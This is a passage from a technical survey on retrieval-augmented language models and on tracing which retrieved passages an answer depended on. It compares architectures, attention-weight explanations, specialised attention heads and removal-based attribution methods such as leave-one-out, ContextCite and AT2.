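On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Izacard and Grave's model gave exactly the right answer 51.4% of the time, against 44.5% for Lewis and colleagues' system. The larger generator and greater number of passages could explain part of the difference. Generator size can't explain all of it, because a 220-million-parameter version, about half the size of Lewis and colleagues' generator, reached 48.2%. Going from 10 to 100 passages added 3.5 points. Izacard and Grave take this gain as evidence that the decoder combines information well, but more passages also raise the chance that one of them states the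 answer outright.

Letting passages exchange information even earlier, in the encoder, may help further. *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) took this approach and beat the best previous system on Natural Questions by 2.5 points with a quarter of its parameters. The model also differs from Fusion-in-Decoder in other ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to this exchange.

### Everything in one prompt

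Most current systems simply paste the retrieved passages into one prompt, together with the question. A person can still list the passages, but the model's vectors no longer keep them apart. In the usual design, each token can attend to itself and to everything before it. Leaving out some steps, one layer changes the vector $h_j$ at position $j$ like this:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

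The sum includes all earlier positions, even those in earlier passages. Suppose the sentence "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House" comes first and "Jørn Utzon came from Denmark" second. While processing the second sentence, the model can copy information about the building into the vector at "Denmark". A later layer that attends to that position then receives content from both sentences, but an attention map would show only the word "Denmark".

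A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a trace. Suppose that, after the first layers, 70% of the vector at "Denmark" comes from its own sentence and 30% from the design sentence. The position that produces the answer then gives a weight of 0.9 to "Denmark" and 0.1 to a word in the design sentence. In the attention map, the design sentence accounts for 10%, but its share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 once we include what arrived through "Denmark". Real layers also transform the vectors in ways that percentages can't describe, but models repeat the mixing in dozens of layers.

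The order of the passages matters too. If the Denmark sentence came first, its vectors could contain nothing from the design sentence, because tokens can't attend forwards. The same attention weight on the same word would then refer to a vector with different content. Fusion-in-Decoder doesn't have this problem because its predictions don't depend on the order of the passages (*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, 2024).

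The Mamba experiments measured such mixing, though in a different architecture. After about ten layers, a probe could determine from the vector at a phone number's digit whether that digit belonged to the requested entry. The digit itself doesn't contain that information; the model had carried it from the question, hundreds of tokens earlier.

It is less clear how much passages mix in practice. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) report in *REFRAG* that attention between retrieved passages is mostly close to zero, which they attribute to search systems removing near-duplicates and returning passages on different subjects. This is reassuring for a prompt with one useful passage and nine irrelevant ones, but less so for multi-hop questions. Two passages that both mention Utzon are related by design, so they are the most likely exceptions.

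Mixing passages in the hidden states also makes it harder than in Fusion-in-Decoder to isolate a passage's effect by deleting it. Removing one passage from a prompt can change the vectors of every passage after it, so the runs with and without that passage differ in more than the missing text.

### Vectors in place of passages

Long prompts are slow and expensive, and some recent systems no longer give the generator the text of every passage. Lin and colleagues cut the retrieved text into chunks of 8, 16 or 32 tokens. A small encoder turns each chunk into one vector, and the generator receives these vectors in place of the words. A second component picks a few chunks to pass on as full text. With chunks of $k$ tokens and a fraction $p$ of them left as text, the input shrinks by a factor of

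$$\frac{k}{1-p+kp}$$

With chunks of 16 tokens and one in ten left as text, the input is compressed by a factor of 16/2.5 = 6.4. With ten passages, the system matched the average accuracy of a comparable model that read the full text and produced its first token 5.26 times as fast.

The average obscures lower scores on some tasks. When Lin and colleagues gave their system eight compressed passages and the ordinary model one full passage, making the inputs about equally long, their system scored higher on most tasks. It scored slightly lower on Natural Questions (22.96% against 23.96%) and far lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (3.30% against 29.24%). Both BoolQ scores are well below chance, so the strict scoring probably rejected many answers because of their form.

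*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compresses whole documents by adding a few extra tokens to the end of each one and keeping only the hidden states at those tokens. The system uses these vectors both to search for documents and to answer from them. Tested on its own with five retrieved documents per question, the compressor scored an average of 39.0 over four question sets at 16-fold compression. The same base model scored 37.7 with the full text and 26.6 without documents.

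Stronger compression loses information, most visibly when the right document is certain to be among those retrieved. Raising the compression factor from 32 to 128 lowered scores by 3.8 points on Natural Questions and by about 7.4 on each of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions. He and colleagues also trained the search and the answering together, and claim that the result beats the best text-based system on Natural Questions. Their results table shows the two about level there, with 50.89 for the compressed system and 51.01 for the text-based one. On MuSiQue the compressed system is well behind, at 18.0 against 25.3.

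An inspector can trace each compressed passage to its source, but the generator no longer reads the source text. The system knows which chunk or document each vector came from, and in both designs the encoder processes each one separately, so the inspector can list the items and delete any of them. However, someone who checks a citation may find the relevant sentence in the document even though the compressor dropped it. He et al. trained their compressor on questions and paraphrases that another language model wrote about each document. They had that model check repeatedly for missing facts, but the training did less to make the compressor keep any facts the model overlooked.

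Compression can also hide a reasoning step in the search itself. In one example, He and colleagues asked a system how many yards the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown, a retired American football player, gained in his first college season. The nephew is Adrian Peterson, who played for Oklahoma. When they converted the system's vectors for this question back into likely words, the list included "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which aren't in the question but are in the document with the answer. They conclude that the system had learned to predict useful clues.

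If so, the model may have started to connect Brown to his nephew before it retrieved anything, and the search log would show only the documents it found. The evidence is thin, however. The list also contained "Neil", "Howard" and "Kentucky", and converting vectors into words has the same weakness as probing, because it doesn't show that the search relied on those words. He et al. say researchers will need to examine transparency as systems come to depend on compressed representations.

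### What a readable store costs

No published experiment seems to give an attention model and a state-space model the same statements and compare how well one can trace the evidence in each. The closest is Michalak's bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, which tested three models that combine attention and state-space layers. He hid a sentence about San Francisco in a collection of essays and asked the models to find it. Every model failed completely when he switched off all attention, but they recovered much of their accuracy when he left on only a few attention heads per layer.

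Michalak concludes that the state-space layers don't contribute to retrieval. The experiment shows only that these models need attention to retrieve, and the state-space layers may still prepare what attention looks up. Models trained with both kinds of layer may also have learned to leave retrieval to attention, whereas pure Mamba models do retrieve, though less well. Knowing which layers retrieve also isn't enough to identify which statement an answer depended on.

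The table compares the designs by what happens when someone deletes an item and by how much credit they can assign.

| Design | Deleting one item | Credit for the answer | Main drawback in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | Other entries keep their vectors | Exact parts of the score in the simplest version | Tested mostly on small, simple texts |
| Original retrieval-augmented generation | Removes one term from the sum | Exact share for each document | No run reads two documents together |
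| kNN-LM | Removes one word occurrence | Exact share for each entry and for the model's memory | Very large store to search for every word |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Other passages keep their encoder vectors | No exact shares | Passages can't inform each other's encoding |
| Passages in one prompt | Can change the vectors of all later passages | No exact shares | Cost of attention grows with the square of the length |
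| Compressed passages | Other compressed vectors stay the same | No exact shares | Vectors may omit details |
| State-space model | Requires reading the text again | No exact shares | Weaker retrieval from long texts |

Keeping knowledge in readable text doesn't by itself make a model less accurate. Izacard and Grave compared an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval to a 770-million-parameter model that could search Wikipedia. The two needed roughly the same amount of storage, but the larger model answered 36.6% of Natural Questions correctly and the smaller one 44.1%. Accuracy losses come from keeping statements separate during the computation, for example when each run of the generator can read only one document.

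A state-space model avoids the growing computational demands of long prompts, but its fixed-size state limits what it can look up. Yarden and colleagues cite a proof that the length of text a recurrent model can reliably retrieve from grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. In their own results, the models struggled even when they were told in advance which entry to keep, so state size isn't the only obstacle.

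Because people can rewrite a readable store, Lewis and colleagues could test whether their system's answers follow it. They asked the system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 edition of Wikipedia as its store, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 edition, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders. Most of the answers therefore followed the store. The 12% are harder to explain, because the system could have learned a former leader's name in training or taken it from a newer article that still mentioned it.

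## Do attention weights identify the evidence that caused the answer?

Current language models mix retrieved passages in their hidden states, but they still compute attention weights, which anyone with access to a model's internals can record. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map and present the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the output. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested whether this is justified. They used recurrent networks with one or two attention layers, which are much simpler than today's models, but the problems they found also affect later uses of attention as evidence.

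### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. They tested this on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and several question-answering datasets, including three bAbI tasks.

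The recurrent encoder in their main model read the text in both directions and gave each word a hidden state that could contain information from every other word. A single attention layer then mixed these hidden states, rather than separately stored sentences, and the result determined the answer.

To measure importance independently, Jain and Wallace removed each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They also computed the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word's input. They compared these rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's $\tau$. This takes every pair of words and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, $D$:

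$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.2, the rankings agree on 60% of pairs. The table shows the average values for the question-answering sets. The last column gives the values for a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, so each word's hidden state contains no information about the other words.

| Question set | Attention and removal, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, simple encoder |
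|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting statements | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting statements | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| CNN news articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The recurrent model correctly answered only 48% of the questions with two supporting statements, so some of the weak agreement there may arise because it hadn't learned the task. That can't explain the result in the first row, where it answered every question correctly. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that irrelevant words add noise, since it hardly matters whether "the" ranks above "of". But the same noise should have affected the comparison between removal and gradients, which agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

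They suspect the encoder is responsible. If a hidden state contains information from the whole text, a high weight on the state at "waste" isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself. The simple encoder avoids this problem but was markedly worse at answering questions.

For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged, and found a set that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every collection. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, in which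 a few words indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

In an example with invented numbers, the encoder has spread a review's negative tone over three hidden states, which push the output towards "negative" by 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total push of 2.00, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 2.07. Heat maps of these weights would highlight different words, but the output would barely change.

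### Erasing the attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They tested only whether attention weights rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. To erase a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights to sum to 1. For example, if three vectors have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, erasing the first leaves weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

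Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. In the main experiments, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences. They erased the sentence with the highest weight and, in a separate run, one chosen at random. Erasing the top sentence nearly always had the larger effect, so the weights contain some information about importance. But the two effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the collection, neither erasure changed the class the model chose.

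Redundancy explains part of this, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed. They also did this in order of the gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

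They also varied how far the encoder mixed the words before attention. With a recurrent encoder and attention over individual words, they often had to erase a large share of a document to change the model's decision. They had to erase much less when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and less still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked the items at least as well as the gradient did. But removing the encoder from the sentence-level models lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

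Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that attention becomes less informative when a model mixes its inputs before attending to them. If so, attention should be more informative in memory networks, which encode each sentence separately, than in current models given several passages in a single prompt, which they mix over dozens of layers. Neither set of experiments tested a memory network.

### The reply

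Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged. A working model computes its weights from its hidden states and might never produce the replacements. The test was also very easy to pass, because in two-way classification the model reduces a review of perhaps 179 words to one number, and many sets of weights give the same number.

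They therefore trained a second model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original, $b$, while attending to different words. Training minimised this quantity for each text:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far apart the two predictions are, the second measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the training rewards different attention. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Models can therefore attend differently and predict almost the same thing, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found by treating each text separately.

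Wiegreffe and Pinter next asked whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals. They imposed each model's weights on a simple network that processes every word in isolation. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
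| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the alternative weights did badly on three. So ordinary training teaches a model to put weight on informative words. But an auditor needs to know which words the first network relied on, and those may not be the words that help a second network.

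On some tasks the attention weights hardly mattered. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the original model to attend equally to every word, its F1 on a set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They conclude that such tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything, and they left both news sets out of their later experiments.

They argue that attention can provide one of several possible explanations, and that this may be enough if the aim is a plausible account. They also say their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account. A plausible account is not enough for someone investigating a poisoned document.

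Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only two-way classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of training on question answering but failed to produce models with different attention. Weights may matter more when the answer is a particular word in the text, though a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that training the model to predict masked words as well as do its main task also made alternative weights harder to find. Presumably this keeps each hidden state closer to its own word. If so, the reliability of attention depends partly on the model's training.

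### Why a weight is not a contribution

Even without an encoder, what an item adds depends on its vector as well as its attention weight, as it did in the memory networks. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, write the output of attention head $h$ at position $i$ as

$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \,\big(W_V^h\, x_j\big)$$

Here $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $x_j$ is that token's hidden state, and $W_V^h$ is a matrix learned in training. The head adds the weight multiplied by a transformed vector, whose length varies. A token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1 adds one of length 0.2. A heat map of the weights would rank the first token higher, even though the second adds almost three times as much.

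Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, sometimes called norm-weighted attention, corrects this mistake but still ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may affect the choice of some word other than the answer. The head's output then passes through another matrix before the model adds it to the outputs of the other heads, so one head can also cancel another's output.

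Attention sinks make the raw weights even harder to interpret. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the input, whatever it is, which leaves little for the rest. In an invented example, a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a retrieved passage a weight of 0.08. If the first token's transformed vector has length 0.05 and the passage's has length 1, the first token adds a vector of length 0.045 to the head's output and the passage adds one of length 0.08, so the passage contributes more even though its weight is less than a tenth as large.

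Current models also have too many attention heads to inspect practically by eye. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 1,024. Averaging over all of them can be misleading because different heads do different jobs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini model a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards and added that his three field goals had measured 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the report. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words, and the average over all heads gave the highest score to a word that seemed arbitrary.

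### One head that finds the answer

If only some heads are informative, researchers can try to find them by experiment. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for them in four models, including Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 3, in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. Extractive questions are those whose answer is a phrase in the passage. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Basu and colleagues wanted to find one circuit for answering from the passage and another for answering from parametric memory.

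The researchers started with 1,000 factual questions and had a large language model write a passage for each. To make a model answer from the passage, they replaced the true answer in it with a similar but false one. For example, they changed "Apple" to "Netflix" in a passage about Apple buying Beats Music, so a model that answered "Netflix" must have taken the name from the passage. To make a model answer from memory, they replaced the company's name with a dash. The model then answered "Apple", even though they had prompted it to use only the passage.

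They searched for the circuits with activation patching. They ran the model with an unrelated subject and answer, then copied the output of one component at a time from that run into the normal run, holding the other components at their normal values. If the normal run's answer became much less likely, that component directly affected it.

About ten attention heads were enough to account for answers taken from the passage. Answers from memory involved more than 30 heads and relied more on the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately between the attention steps. The two circuits overlapped little. Switching off the passage circuit in the smaller Llama model lowered its accuracy from 84% to 12% on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain substituted answers.

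Within the passage circuit, a few attention heads concentrated their weight on the words of the answer. Basu and colleagues built an attribution method from one of these heads. For each word the model writes, the method finds the part of the passage where this head's attention is highest. It then ranks those parts, without an extra run of the model. On several question sets, this method located the answer more accurately than asking the model for its source, searching for the most similar sentence, or using gradients. On HotpotQA questions that need only one passage, its F1 was about 20% higher than the alternatives'.

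Most of these scores measure whether the method finds the sentence that contains the answer. That sentence doesn't always cause the model's answer, but it nearly always does when the passage contains a substituted answer, because the model could hardly have produced the false answer from memory. For longer answers, where no single phrase is the source, Basu and colleagues removed the sentences the method had chosen. This made the original response much less likely, and the drop was larger than when they removed the sentences chosen by the other methods.

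The same head is misleading when the model answers from memory. Basu and colleagues found that it still attends strongly to the place in the passage where the answer should be. In the Beats Music example, the model writes "Apple" while the head attends to the dash. An attribution tool based on this head would cite the sentence with the dash as the source of "Apple", even though that sentence doesn't contain the word.

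The head therefore appears to find where the passage answers the question, whether or not the model uses that answer. In a normal passage that says Apple bought Beats Music, the attention would look just as convincing, and nobody could tell from the weights whether the model took the name from the passage or from memory. The same ambiguity makes post-rationalised citations hard to detect.

The experiment also shows that strong enough attention in the right heads can make the model answer from the passage, even when attention is poor evidence of what caused an answer. Basu and colleagues took questions that the model had answered from memory and greatly increased the attention to the answer's place in the passage, in the heads of the three most important layers. The model then answered 92% of the questions from the passage. In the unmodified runs, the attention pointed to the right place but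 was too weak to outweigh the model's memory.

### Heads that read and heads that recall

Telling the two origins apart requires looking at what the heads output as well as where they attend. Kahardipraja and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, three open-weight model families. They first worked backwards through the network from an answer's score, assigning a share of that score to each component. This gives each head $h$ a relevance $R_h$, which reflects the vectors and the later layers as well as the attention weights.

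They then compared two situations. In the open-book runs, a passage contained a false answer and the model repeated it. In the closed-book runs, there was no passage and the model gave the right answer from memory. A head's score is the difference between its average relevance in the two:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(\text{false answer})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(\text{right answer})\big]$$

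The 100 highest-scoring heads are the "in-context heads", which read the prompt, and the 100 lowest-scoring are the "parametric heads", which recall facts from training.

To check these labels, Kahardipraja and colleagues switched off the heads and measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in the response. In Llama 3.1, switching off 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered this score by 14% to 64%, depending on the question set. Switching off 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while switching off random heads made almost no difference. The heads found on one set of questions also mattered on another.

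They also found that switching off 20 of their in-context heads did about as much damage as switching off 100 heads chosen by attention weights alone. This supports the arithmetic above, since selecting heads by a measure that includes what they write identified the important ones more efficiently than selecting them only by where they attend.

Reading and recalling aren't completely separate. Switching off the in-context heads also made the model worse at answering without a passage, probably because some of them process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore divided the in-context heads into task heads, which process the question, and retrieval heads, which copy words from the passage. To test the retrieval heads, they hid the title of a famous poem in an unrelated biography and forced these heads to attend to it. Llama 3.1 then reproduced the title with a score of 93%, compared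 with 16% when they forced random heads to attend to it.

They used the retrieval heads to build a source tracker. For the first word of an answer, the tracker estimates how strongly each retrieval head's output favours that word. A probe trained on these estimates classifies the word as coming from the passage or from memory. If it came from the passage, the tracker combines the heads' attention weights to find its exact position. This should help with cases like the dash, because a head that attends to a dash is unlikely to favour "Apple", even if its attention weight is high.

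The first column of the table gives the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen word from a passage higher than a randomly chosen word from memory, so guessing would give 50%. The other two columns show how often each method found the right position.

| Model | Passage or memory | Position, from attention | Position, from backward relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95% | 97% | 98% |
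| Mistral | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 | 94% | 84% | 96% |

Tracing relevance backwards was more accurate in all three models, especially Gemma 2, but it takes an extra pass through the network. The attention method uses weights the model has already computed.

Kahardipraja and colleagues call these results preliminary. They trained the probe on questions whose passages contradict the known answer, because the model's answer then shows whether it came from the passage or from memory. In everyday use, the two usually agree, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used, and the model may even use both at once. Good results on contradictory passages make the tracker promising for everyday use, but they don't establish that it works there.

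### Fitting attention to the effects of removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took a more direct route. They define a source's influence as the effect of removing it and learn which heads' attention predicts that effect. Their method, AT2, gives every head $h$ in every layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores source $s$ by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

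$\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source, averaged over the words of the output. Here is an example with two heads and invented numbers:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Score with coefficients 0.9 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Passage B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The plain average ranks passage A first. If removing passages in past tests showed that only the first head's attention predicts a change in the output, the fitted coefficients would rank passage B first.

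To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 more times on each, removing about half of the sources at random each time. They removed sources by blocking attention to their tokens in every layer and head, a technique known as attention knockout. This leaves the text in place, so the other tokens keep their positions.

A knockout in a single layer or head can't show that an answer is independent of a passage, because the passage's content can still reach the answer through later words that have already absorbed it, as in the Opera House example. Blocking the passage everywhere prevents this.

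Training AT2 took the equivalent of 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring the sources of a new answer then took less than half the time of one run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how much less likely the output became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as methods that perform dozens of removals for every answer, including ContextCite, an earlier method from the same group. It worked well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where simply averaging the attention weights gave poor results. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those learned on the task itself.

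This answers part of the 2019 objection. Attention weights can predict the effects of removing evidence if someone has first measured such effects and used them to choose the heads. But AT2 only predicts the result of a removal, and it can be wrong for a particular answer. It also adds up separate scores for the sources, so it can't represent cases where one statement matters only when another is present.

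The choice of training examples may also limit such predictions. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to image regions and trains it only on cases where the model's final answer was correct. The method may be less reliable when the model makes a mistake, which is often when someone wants to know what the model relied on.

### Copied answers and other answers

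Nearly all the good results for individual heads come from answers that the model can copy from a passage. When Basu and colleagues tested their one-head method on comparison questions with one-word "yes" or "no" answers, its F1 was only 0.14. The word "yes" usually isn't in the passage, so a copying head has nothing to find. When they asked the model to include supporting words from the passage in its answer, the F1 rose to 0.48. This makes the evidence easier to trace, but it changes the output, and the model may select the supporting words after determining the answer.

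The method also did worse on multi-hop questions, which require several statements. In the smaller Llama model, its F1 fell from 0.59 on one-hop questions to 0.51 on two-hop and 0.43 on five-hop questions, though few examples had more than two hops. Basu and colleagues had found the head using only one-hop questions, and they suggest repeating the search with multi-hop ones.

When an answer is copied, an auditor can test the attention weights by editing the text that the attention points to and running the model again. Suppose a retrieval head points to "Denmark" in the sentence about Utzon, and the auditor changes the word to "Norway". If the answer becomes "Norway", the model can take its answer from that place, and the head pointed to the right evidence in the second run. If the answer stays "Denmark", the model answered from memory or from another passage, so the attention in the second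 run was misleading. As with edits that test a citation, neither result proves what the model relied on in the first run.

Even a successful check covers only the statement that contains the answer. A head that copies "Denmark" need not attend to the sentence about who designed the Opera House, even if the model needs that sentence. Different heads in an earlier layer may have already processed it.

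## Can removing retrieved items show which ones the answer depended on?

The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on a passage is to delete the passage, run the model again and compare the results. The second run shows what the model does with that input when that passage is missing, which an attention map can't show because it describes only one run. Context attribution methods score each part of an input by its influence on a given output, and most rely on some form of removal.

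### Leaving out one passage at a time

The basic method is leave-one-out. It takes the answer the model originally wrote and calculates how likely the model is to write exactly that answer, first with all the passages and then with one of them missing. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of source $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

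Here $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $C$ the full set of sources. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows an example with three passages and invented numbers.

| Passages in the input | Log-probability of the answer | Probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −0.2 | 0.82 | |
| B and C (A removed) | −2.3 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
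| A and C (B removed) | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| A and B (C removed) | −0.1 | 0.90 | −0.1 |

Removing passage A lowers the answer's probability from 82% to 10%, so the answer depended on A for this input. Removing B hardly changes the probability. Removing C raises it slightly, which gives C a negative score. Perhaps C mentions a rival answer. A high attention weight on A would not have established any of this, as Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments showed.

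Passage A can get this score even if it doesn't support the answer. If the model misread A and wrote something false, a person can use the score to find A, whereas a search for supporting passages might find nothing.

### Cheaper ways to estimate the scores

With 100 sources, leave-one-out needs 101 runs of the model, which is a lot if the model has 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts:

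- **Reusing earlier work.** Tokens can't attend forwards, so deleting the 40th sentence leaves the vectors of the first 39 unchanged. Storing those vectors saves about half of the computation and doesn't alter the scores.
- **Testing groups first.** The method removes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the largest effects, and tests single sentences only within those. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
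- **Using a smaller model.** A model with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the same family calculates the scores for the large model's answer.
- **Filtering with the smaller model.** The small model discards the sources with the lowest scores, and the large model scores the rest. Keeping half of the sources preserved 90% of the important ones.

Together these can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast, so scoring the sources takes a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. The small model is probably the riskiest substitute, because it may need a passage to produce a fact that the large model remembers from training. Its scores would then show a dependence that the large model doesn't have. The two models' scores correlate well on average, but such errors are still possible for particular answers.

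Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by removing many sources at once. Their method, which came before AT2, has four steps:

1. Make random versions of the input, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, calculate the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, called the logit. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1 but logits have no limits, so they suit a formula that adds up effects.
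3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences are present.
4. Use each sentence's coefficient in that formula as its score.

With two sentences and invented numbers, the results could look like this:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 |
| A | 0.73 | 1 |
| B | 0.12 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3 |

The formula starts at −3, adds 4 if A is present and adds 1 if B is present. A's score is therefore 4 and B's is 1. With many sentences, the fit is a compromise. If $v_{ji}$ is 1 when version $j$ contains sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $g_j$ is the logit for that version, the method chooses the starting value $b$ and the scores $w_i$ that minimise

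$$\sum_j \Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises every score that isn't zero, so most sentences end up with a score of exactly zero. This procedure, known as LASSO, works here because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99 runs. The number of runs required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

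Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the repeated runs with retrieved items removed take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. These runs can happen in parallel, and one set can score the sources for every statement in the answer.

### Comparing whole distributions

Both methods look only at the probability of the words that the model wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead compare the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and measures how far the distribution moves at each token $r_j$ of the original answer:

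$$\text{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\big(p(r_j \mid C, Q)\,\|\,p(r_j \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, Q)\big)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $P'$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P'\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no words in common. This upper limit prevents the enormous scores that KL divergence alone can produce when removing an item makes a word almost impossible.

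However, the divergence has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. Suppose only two words are possible. If removing one sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, and removing another raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.15 bits in both cases. Leave-one-out would give 0.59 in the first case and −0.59 in the second.

ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence, like leave-one-out. MuSiQue inputs have 94 sentences on average, so ARC-JSD takes about three times as many runs on them as ContextCite, which usually takes 32.

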